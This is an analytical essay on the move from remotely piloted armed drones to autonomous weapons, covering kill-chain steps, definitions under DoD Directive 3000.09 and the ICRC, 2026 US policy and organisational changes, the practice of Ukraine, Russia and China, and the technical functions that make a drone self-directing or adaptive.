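# From Remotely Operated Drones to Autonomous Weapons: Decision Time, Personnel Costs and Safety

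## Remote control and sensor-triggered fire

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. In the most familiar kind, a crew on the ground flies the aircraft over a radio or satellite link, watches its video, chooses a target and fires. A US MQ-1 Predator first fired a Hellfire missile in combat over Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-114 Hellfire*. The larger MQ-9 Reaper entered service six years later.

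After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors and software determine what it strikes, where and when. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, many of them to shoot down incoming missiles. Military planners now want a drone that navigates on its own, adapts to what it encounters and fires when its sensor data match a target. They expect such drones to shorten the time between sensing and firing and to require fewer people per weapon. Judging either claim requires a fairly exact account of who does what during a strike.

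### A strike by remote control

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two: a pilot who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. Operators at a forward base handle takeoff and landing from a launch-and-recovery station, and a crew in the continental United States controls the aircraft by satellite for the rest of the flight.

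American airmen call the six steps of an attack (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it for "dynamic" targets, which are identified during the day's operations rather than planned three or four days earlier. Most Predator and Reaper strikes were against dynamic targets, according to Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article from the years when both aircraft flew.

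Suppose the target is a truck carrying a rocket launcher. To find it, the crew searches an area that commanders chose beforehand. The drone stays in the air for many hours and sends back infrared and daylight video, but a person has to notice the truck. Fixing the target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. The sensor operator zooms in or switches cameras, and staff compare the picture with other intelligence. Tracking means keeping the sensors on the truck continuously. If the crew loses it, they may have to repeat the fix, because nobody can be sure that the next truck is the same one.

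In the next step, called "target", people decide how to respond. The crew contacts a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes for troops on the ground. The ground commander works with a targeting specialist, who estimates the harm to bystanders, and a military lawyer, who checks the strike against the law of armed conflict. If both findings are acceptable, the commander asks the first one-star officer up the chain of command for permission. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

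Once the strike is approved, the controller sends the crew an attack briefing, the crew runs its checklists, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The Hellfire steers toward a spot of laser light, which the sensor operator has to hold on the target until impact. In *Inside look*, Clausen describes a 20-year-old Predator operator doing this against moving vehicles while coping with a delay of one and a half seconds. A person can still change the outcome while the missile is in the air. If the situation on the ground changes and the controller calls an abort, the sensor operator moves the laser spot to empty ground and the missile follows it. Afterwards, people use the same cameras to see the result and judge whether to strike again. Thompson reports that the process took from a few minutes to several hours from identification to strike.

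Machines already do much of this work, including the missile's homing. But at each point where the attack can continue or stop, a person has a current picture of this particular truck.

### The same strike on a sensor match

When a weapon fires on a sensor match, people do most of their work before launch. Planners load a target profile, which *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the British disarmament group Article 36, defines as the conditions under which a system will apply force. For a launcher, these might be an outline seen from above, the heat of an engine and a range of speeds. The planners also set a search area and a time limit, and they make their legal and collateral-damage judgments for that whole area and period.

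After launch, the first five of the six steps happen without people. A sensor sweeps the ground (find). Software scores how closely each object fits the profile (fix) and follows the best candidate (track). If the score passes a threshold that people chose earlier, the software selects the object (target) and the weapon fires or dives (engage). The sixth step, assessment, may not happen, because a munition that destroys itself sends back no pictures afterward, and someone needs another sensor in the area to learn what it hit.

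With sensor-triggered weapons, identification, legal review and approval all move to before launch. A lawyer who once reviewed a strike on a particular truck at a particular place and time must now consider every object that could match the target profile, anywhere in the area, until the weapon shuts down. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, places the same duty on commanders in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), because the user of such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object triggers a strike. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes the same shift: planners no longer stipulate times and places for the use of force, and sensors, algorithms and actuators carry out their decision. Software determines when to fire, and nobody can abort the strike unless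 a communications link survives and someone is watching.

People still decide to attack, but they choose a class of targets rather than a specific target they can see. Much of the argument over "meaningful human control" is about whether such a decision is good enough.

"Sense-and-trigger" is a convenient description of this mechanism, not an official category. It covers very crude devices as well as very sophisticated ones.

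### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Official definitions of autonomous weapons start from what the operator still has to do. The US Defense Department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ..." The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, was "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change looks cosmetic.

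The directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends almost entirely on the word "select", which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. One particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile that an operator sends after a particular formation is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it homes in without help, while a missile that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen, therefore counts as semi-autonomous.

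The ICRC's definition is almost the same but describes how the weapon works. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, information from sensors (heat, shape, movement, sound, electromagnetic signals) triggers the force on the basis of a "generalized target profile". The weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to qualify. Autonomy only in navigation, or in locking on to a pre-defined target, is not enough, and software that only helps people decide is a separate subject.

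Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this shared approach the "standard view" and object that it is too broad because, read literally, it could cover a combat dog. The alternative is to require more capability of the machine. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the country had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose the definition to support that statement. Britain has since relaxed the definition, and Lundgren and Wood are right that such a strict one doesn't help people discuss existing weapons.

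Diplomats have now settled on a definition close to the standard view. On 5 September 2026, after years of talks in Geneva, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines *lethal* autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Shortly before, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair had put on record the understandings that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and that it includes weapons that pick their own targets within a class. Lundgren and Wood think this is also too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so an interceptor that nobody built to kill might count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

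A looser vocabulary classifies weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as in the Reaper strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody watches or can stop it. Under the directive, a supervised weapon that needs no further input to fire is an autonomous weapon, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists "on the loop" separately from full autonomy. The operator of a supervised weapon can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but only with enough time and information to do so.

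### Three old weapons

A naval mine, a ship's gun and a radar-hunting munition show how these definitions behave, and how old the mechanism is.

Once armed, many naval mines detect the sound or magnetic field of a passing hull and explode when the signal matches a set pattern, without anyone approving or supervising the attack. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. They also fit the US directive's definition, but the directive exempts them from its rules on review and approval. Mines have the worst humanitarian record of any precursor to modern autonomous weapons. The ICRC notes that militaries tightly limit their use of most autonomous weapons but use mines much more freely, with humanitarian consequences that led states to restrict some kinds and ban anti-personnel landmines.

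A close-in weapon system is a fast-firing gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects an object, its software checks the object's speed and course against a profile, and the gun fires. A sailor can watch and interrupt. Both definitions cover this system, and it is labeled "human on the loop". The Department of Defense nevertheless exempts such weapons from the special review by senior officials that other new autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers only supervised systems that defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and only when they fire at objects and not at people. A similar exemption covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles.

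The radar-hunting loitering munition is hard to classify. It circles over an area, listens for the emissions of an air-defense radar and dives on the source. If it attacks whichever radar of a given type happens to switch on, it is autonomous under both definitions, and the exemption for local defense does not apply because the munition hunts for targets. If the operator has already located one radar and sends the munition to that spot, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker turns on. The same airframe with the same software can therefore fall into either category, depending on how much the operator knew at launch.

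Weapons that fire when sensor data match a target profile are not new. Apart from mines, the older ones have been tolerable because militaries restrict how they use them. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in current use attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time.

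Newer designs relax several of those limits at once. A mobile weapon goes to places its planners have not seen, and Lundgren and Wood treat mobility as a core capability of offensive systems. With a wider search area and a longer mission, the sensor encounters more objects, and the scene has more time to change after the last human judgment. Swarming and the orchestration software that assigns targets and tasks across many weapons multiply both effects.

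Engineers can write down the trigger of a mine as a few thresholds, but a neural network that has learned to recognize launchers from thousands of images stores its target profile in numbers that nobody can read as a list of conditions. The planner therefore knows the profile mainly through tests. If the network keeps learning during the mission, the test results no longer apply to the weapon in flight. The ICRC concludes that a system that learns during the mission would probably be indiscriminate by nature and so unlawful, and Lundgren and Wood also doubt that any military could lawfully field it.

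### Doctrine, policy and practice

Claims that armed forces "are moving to autonomy" often conflate doctrine, policy and practice, which can change separately. Doctrine is how forces are taught to fight, as in the Air Force publication on targeting, which sets out six steps. Policy is what a government permits and who must approve it. Directive 3000.09 is policy, though a 2026 order requires the Department of Defense to revise it. Practice is what units actually have and use. The department defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

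A permissive policy is weak evidence of what a military does in practice, and so is a video of a successful trial. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Yet as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had developed any.

### The case for autonomy

Official support for autonomy goes back at least to 2012, the year of the first directive. That year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The argument for autonomy rests on three premises, and each supports a different amount of it.

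Remotely operated weapons depend on communication links that can fail. A Reaper crew in the United States works through a satellite connection, and an enemy who can jam it stops the crew from seeing and firing. The Congressional Research Service says the expected military use of lethal autonomous weapons is to operate where communications are poor or absent. If communications would be lost, that is a reason, though only where the link doesn't work, to take the human out of the loop altogether during the attack, because a supervisor needs a link as much as a pilot does.

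People are too slow to approve each shot when a ship is under missile attack, and the directive exempts time-critical defense for that reason. The Reaper strike takes minutes or hours, mostly to establish what the target is and whether anyone may attack it, so a signal delay of a second and a half hardly matters. Automating the trigger would save little time there unless these checks were also made faster, moved to before launch or dropped. The slowness of people is therefore a reason not to require approval of every shot, but it still leaves room for a human on the loop, provided that the person has time to intervene.

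One argument for autonomous weapons is that crews cost too much. Each Reaper in flight needs a pilot and a sensor operator, plus relief shifts for round-the-clock missions and maintenance crews. An air force cannot staff thousands of drones that way. But this justifies only using fewer people per weapon. Having one operator supervise many drones could achieve that, if one person can supervise that many and the work does not shift to maintenance, planning and analysis.

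## How far military doctrine has changed

The American argument for autonomy predates the first directive. In the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), Werner Dahm, then its chief scientist, advised the service's leaders on what research to fund to make it as strong as possible in 2030. He argued that autonomy would both reduce the number of people the Air Force needed and let it act faster than enemies who still relied on human decisions. Since then, the Pentagon's aims, rules, budgets and fielded weapons have changed at very different speeds.

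### The argument in 2010 and 2012

Dahm's covering letter lists its conclusions roughly in order of priority, and costs come first. Manpower cost more than energy or maintenance, yet there was little research on reducing that cost. Dahm proposed more autonomy and "augmentation" of the people who remained, including with drugs and implants. Speed is the fifth of nineteen points. Dahm wrote that adaptable autonomous systems would bring an advantage over adversaries "limited to human planning and decision speeds". In the executive summary, Dahm predicted that by 2030 people would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes".

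Dahm wrote that autonomy could let the Air Force do the same work with fewer people or, equivalently, more work with the same number. Only the first would shrink the payroll. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that Dahm was blunter in public, where he spoke of manpower efficiencies "which we desperately need". FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, found the argument difficult to deny but doubted that the Air Force's culture could accommodate it, since the service insisted on calling its drones "remotely piloted aircraft".

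Much of what Dahm wanted to automate was office work. In the U.S. Air Force publication *Air Force's 'Technology Horizons' makes science fiction a reality*, he pointed to air operations centers, where several hundred people assemble each day's orders for air missions. Software could handle many of the steps, so fewer people would have to deploy. The covering letter does not mention weapons that choose their own targets.

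Dahm also named verification and validation as the main obstacle. In this process, engineers must show that a system meets its specification and does what its users need before the Air Force certifies it for use. Highly adaptive software can receive so many different inputs that testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. Dahm wrote that the Air Force could therefore certify only fairly low levels of autonomy, and that a solution might take a decade or more. He added that adversaries might skip certification and field such systems sooner, an argument American officials were still making in 2026.

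The Defense Science Board took up the subject two years later in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Pentagon had asked the board to look for opportunities to use autonomy "more aggressively", a phrase in the report that people often quote as the board's own advice. The board did conclude that the military was underusing autonomy, but its examples were automatic takeoff and landing, navigation between waypoints, route planning and returning to base after losing the radio link, none of which involves firing a weapon.

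The board was more cautious than Dahm on both claims. It wrote that the "true value" of uncrewed systems was "not to provide a direct human replacement" but to extend what people can do, including by reacting faster than humans can. It thought savings in manpower "may be an important benefit" if designers enabled one person to operate several vehicles. So far, some new capabilities had instead raised staffing and training costs to levels the board called unsustainable. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* highlighted the report's remark that the Air Force considered crewing its uncrewed aircraft its most critical staffing problem. The board also listed "reduced speed of decision making" as a possible unintended consequence, alongside data overload, in a table of design trade-offs.

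The board assumed that people would keep supervising autonomous systems, writing that all such systems have human supervisors "at some level". It urged the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy", because a single grade for a whole vehicle would be misleading. A drone might fly itself throughout a mission, for example, while a person handled its sensors in one phase and its route in another. The board told designers to decide which tasks to give the computer and which to give the person for each function and each phase of a mission.

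Both documents carry a disclaimer that they were not official policy. But they established an aim, which others soon extended to the whole strike. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the Predator and Reaper could be seen as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems".

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, four months after the board reported. Its central rule, which remains in force, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

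That rule has never required a human in the loop. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and the judgment can come well before the shot, for example when a captain decides to switch a ship's gun to automatic. In a later study quoted by C4ISRNet (2016), a defense technology news site, the board found that the directive contained "no proscriptions for the development of lethal autonomous weapon systems" and only required a more rigorous review.

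In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's text does not support this. If someone had to approve every attack, no weapon would meet its definition of an autonomous weapon or fit its separate category for autonomous weapons that an operator merely supervises. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible for activating the weapon, which is true but a much weaker assurance.

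The directive requires two rounds of review by senior officials. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

The early round examines the design and the plans. Under the Department of Defense's rules, the weapon must leave room for human judgment. It must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator for instructions. Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to attacks on unintended targets. The developers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the later round, officials check for realistic tests, trained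 operators, controls that those operators can understand, and a final legal review. For an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

Many weapons do not need this panel's review. Besides mines and supervised local defense, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important in practice. It covers drones with terminal guidance, so a military can buy thousands of them without review by the three officials.

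Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 revision, which added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help program managers prepare for the review. The revision was about as permissive as the previous version. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who took on the revision in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology.

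### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The order contains very little about what should change. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and leaves the rest to the Pentagon.

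The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Trump instead required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it. A person who monitors and corrects a system is on the loop. The definition applies to all AI in national security, including software unrelated to weapons, so it is not enough to show a plan for weapons. But it would not stop an official who wanted to replace human approval with supervision.

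The timetable is also odd. In 2026 Trump asked for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, but the new weapons policy was due a month before that deadline. Dahm had treated the lack of such methods as the main obstacle to highly autonomous systems.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the published policy. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without announcing it.

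People who know the subject disagree about how much is at stake. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that removing people from decisions in the kill chain would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress should write the human role into law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. That seems right for the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which is workable but easy to exploit. It is less clear for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that two administrations could apply to very different weapons.

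### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The strongest evidence that doctrine itself has changed is a new version of the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, which is not public. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026, citing internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved it in April. Joint doctrine guides all the services, including the Air Force with its six steps. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a summary of the Bloomberg story, the revision opens the way to more AI in choosing targets.

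The most discussed phrase in the doctrine refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as an evolution from today's human in the loop. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, concluded that the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to monitoring them. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, gave a more modest account in a Chinese-language item, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). It reported that the revision raises the possibility of a transition, but that humans still initiate the action under present rules. Sputnik is not a reliable source on the Pentagon, but it had little reason to understate the change. Its account also fits the quoted phrase better, since a description of future systems does not change a targeting officer's current instructions.

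Even on that reading, "initiates actions" could mean that software starts a search, proposes a target to a commander, or fires. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). His promise is compatible with the new doctrine if AI only proposes, but not if a strike goes ahead unless someone objects. Until the Pentagon publishes the text, outsiders cannot tell which it intends.

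The reasons for the revision are familiar from 2010. Planners want to increase the tempo of operations, according to Wondrasek, and the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might force the United States to use fully autonomous systems, according to Sputnik. The drafters also warned that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that commanders should not rely too heavily on its output without human oversight. Wondrasek says the revision contains no ethical guidelines to accompany these warnings. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the revision as the product of years of study.

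### Budgets and new organizations

The Pentagon's spending and organization have changed much faster than its rules. In August 2023, seven months after signing the revised directive, Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the program to hasten decisions about lethal autonomous weapons and foresaw immense technical and personnel problems. Press reports at the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds.

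The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over Replicator's work. Its budget was $225 million, and for fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the growth in drone spending, because the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, mostly for other offices, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The new request is roughly four times that total, though the two figures don't cover the same programs, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Brennan Center also uses "autonomous" loosely, for weapons with "varying degrees of human involvement", so the sum is a poor guide to how many of them would select their own targets.

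Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has meanwhile reorganized the people who buy and use drones. In January 2026 he called for an "AI-first" force. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that by July he had ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems and for defenses against them, who would report directly to top leadership. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described revised guidance, issued in November, to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons that shoot down drones. Buying these weapons faster can quickly bring more autonomy, because the directive already exempts many supervised weapons that protect bases and ships.

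The largest of these changes is Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own equipment and people. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own command beneath it. Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and a new command of this type needs legislation. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is supposed to bring it to initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

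According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth said in the speech that the "autonomous and robotic revolution" had enormous implications for doctrine. But Hegseth's examples concerned purchasing. Hegseth said Ukraine showed that a military needs a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", and described soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs working together to improve equipment quickly. Much of Ukraine's success has come from people adapting equipment between missions, changing radios, software and airframes every few weeks. An army can be very good at this without having environmentally adaptive drones, which change their own route or behavior in flight.

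Project Agincourt's leaders set out the command's official mission in a memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing troops and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and by "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. The mission does not cover shorter decisions or smaller crews, or set a rule on who approves an attack, so a force of cheap drones, each with its own pilot, could fulfill it.

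The same memorandum gave Project Agincourt until 4 December 2026 to issue directions to the services on robotics career fields, and it set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a choice of commander. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the leaders wrote, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead. The project's sponsors justify it partly as a way to save money, but for now it is adding a headquarters, several subordinate commands and a new class of specialists. These may be sensible investments, but any account of the personnel that autonomy requires should include them.

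### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine's move toward autonomy grew out of battlefield practice, mainly because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. Its case for autonomy therefore rests more on weak communications than on decision time or staffing. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". The government made uncrewed systems a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. Wondrasek repeats an unconfirmed report that a small swarm cut its communications near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and struck targets that no person had chosen. Ukraine denies fielding such weapons. Even if the report is accurate, it describes a test of a few drones in a war in which Ukraine launches up to 9,000 a day.

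Russia has also created a branch for uncrewed systems, but its diplomats have been clearer about their opposition to new rules than about how its forces plan to use autonomous weapons. In talks on these weapons, they have argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported. Russia's position leaves its forces free to delegate as much as they like, but is not evidence that they have done so.

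Chinese officials talk more openly about the direction of war. In a 2019 white paper, the government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war that relies on AI throughout. At the Geneva talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but proposed an extremely narrow definition of them. The definition covers only weapons that, among other features, act without any human control for their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Because this excludes almost any weapon that can be switched off, China could sign such a ban and still build everything that the US directive calls an autonomous weapon.

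American officials often treat the intentions of these countries as settled. In NSPM-11 Trump said that competitors already use autonomous technologies with "little regard" for human oversight. Ross Coffman, a retired general who helped lead the US Army's modernization command, told Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its AI sensor detects movement, which is a very old kind of trigger apart from the AI. He may well be right about what those countries are developing, but he gave his own assessment and cited no document. In 2010 Dahm predicted something similar as a possibility. Sixteen years later officials state it as fact, though the public evidence on Russian and Chinese doctrine remains thin.

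America's allies use wording similar to its own. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares them. Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" and, elsewhere, for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. None of these wordings clearly requires a person to approve each attack.

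### Where doctrine leads and where it trails

American doctrine on who starts an attack has changed faster than practice. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a manual that anticipates AI-initiated action. A month earlier, officials had not confirmed that the country had developed any lethal autonomous weapon. Autonomous Warfare Command has a mission and deadlines, but it has no commander and no law establishing it. In both cases, officials have described a future force but could still build a different one.

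Doctrine has lagged behind equipment that is useful right away. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that units in the recent wars had often first learned to use autonomous systems in combat, and had used them in ways the developers never expected. Because those wars were urgent, the autonomous technology then in the field had also bypassed the formal test process. The same has happened in Ukraine on a far larger scale, with frontline units changing their drones faster than any staff could write manuals for them.

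The clearest American case is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that commanders use to find targets and plan strikes. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command was already using Maven by March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record with its own stable budget. Feinberg's memorandum put AI-assisted decisions at the center of the plan to connect sensors with weapons. Yet Maven recommends targets and does not fire at them, so it falls outside the definitions in Directive 3000.09, and the three senior officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon do not have to approve it.

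## What makes a drone self-directing and adaptive

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine can do very little without a pilot. A soldier in video goggles steers a quadcopter into a truck or a trench, and if the radio link breaks, the drone usually crashes or drifts off course. Engineers have been automating the pilot's job one part at a time, and people tend to call the result "autonomous" whichever part was automated. Ukraine has no legal definition of the word, and its forces often apply it to any uncrewed vehicle, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

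### Self-direction, adaptation and automation

A drone is automated when its designers have fixed its response to each condition in advance. For example, one widely used Ukrainian guidance kit has a cruise mode for jammed areas. When the pilot switches it on, the drone holds its height, speed and heading until it leaves the jammed area, so anyone who knows the settings can predict the flight.

A drone is self-directing when a person gives it a goal and its software plans and carries out the movements and tasks needed to reach it. It is environmentally adaptive when it changes its route, sensing or behavior in response to conditions it meets during the mission. A drone can have either ability without the other. For example, a self-directing drone could plan a whole route from a goal and a map, then fly into a storm because it can't change that route. The American company Skydio makes a drone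 that is adaptive without being self-directing. It maps its surroundings with six cameras and avoids obstacles while a pilot chooses where it goes.

Self-directing drones differ from automated ones in degree, because people wrote all of the software for both. A workable test is whether planners could have listed the drone's possible responses before launch. They could do this for a drone that can only hold its course or turn back, but not for one that calculates a new route around an air-defense battery nobody knew about.

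American officers blur this distinction when they describe the drones they want. In Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’*, Brigadier General Travis McIntosh described self-direction when he set the threshold at "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot". On the same panel in October 2025, Major General Clair Gill said that "we basically program it, tell it what to do" and that the algorithms then execute it. This sounds more like automation with a better interface, even if soldiers type their orders into a language model.

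Learning after deployment differs from adaptation because it changes the software that determines what a drone does. In practice, engineers manage this learning between missions, so someone can test each new version before it flies. When a new type of Russian drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for aircraft, needs about a week to collect recordings for retraining, and then updates every station remotely. The Russian company Kronshtadt has developed a system that lets military units retrain their drones' recognition software on their own footage, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. There is no good evidence that any fielded drone rewrites its own recognition software in flight.

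None of these properties makes a drone an autonomous weapon under the US directive, since a reconnaissance drone may plan and adapt very well without carrying a weapon.

### The functions involved

According to CSIS's event record *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, engineers usually add two functions to a small drone: autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, and target recognition. In more ambitious designs, the drones also replan their missions and coordinate with one another.

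**Navigation without satellites.** A drone that has lost its satellite signal has to estimate its position from its own sensors. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the movements since the last known position. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. A camera can help by measuring how features on the ground shift between frames. Software can also correct the drift by matching the camera's picture with satellite images or terrain data loaded before launch. The method needs visible landmarks. Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 meters because the cameras found too few distinct features from higher up. The company later extended it to 300 meters.

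The software works out where the drone is and how to steer back to its path, but people supply the maps, the destination and usually the path itself. Ukraine's long-range strike drones typically follow more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners choose to evade Russian air defenses. The best known, the Lyutyi, flies 1,250 kilometers into Russia and reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It flies parts of its route alone, but an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand. One Lyutyi operator told Bondar that each mission comes with a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages.

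**Target recognition.** Software finds regions of a daylight or infrared camera image that may contain an object, assigns each a class such as "tank" or "truck", and follows the object from frame to frame. People choose the classes and the training pictures, and in most systems a person decides whether to attack. Bondar reports that recognition range in Ukraine has grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat and two kilometers in the best conditions. In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukrainian troops use AI, a soldier says the software can detect a target a kilometer away that the pilot may not see.

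The object classes a recognition system uses describe what an object looks like, not whose it is. The Ukrainian recognition kit ZIR can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but a person still has to know which minivan is carrying soldiers.

In **terminal guidance**, the pilot finds the target in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target's movement in the picture while another flies the drone, correcting for wind and for the target's turns. The pilot can still adjust the aim slightly while the link lasts. The software doesn't have to identify the target. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, follows a high-contrast moving object without classifying it.

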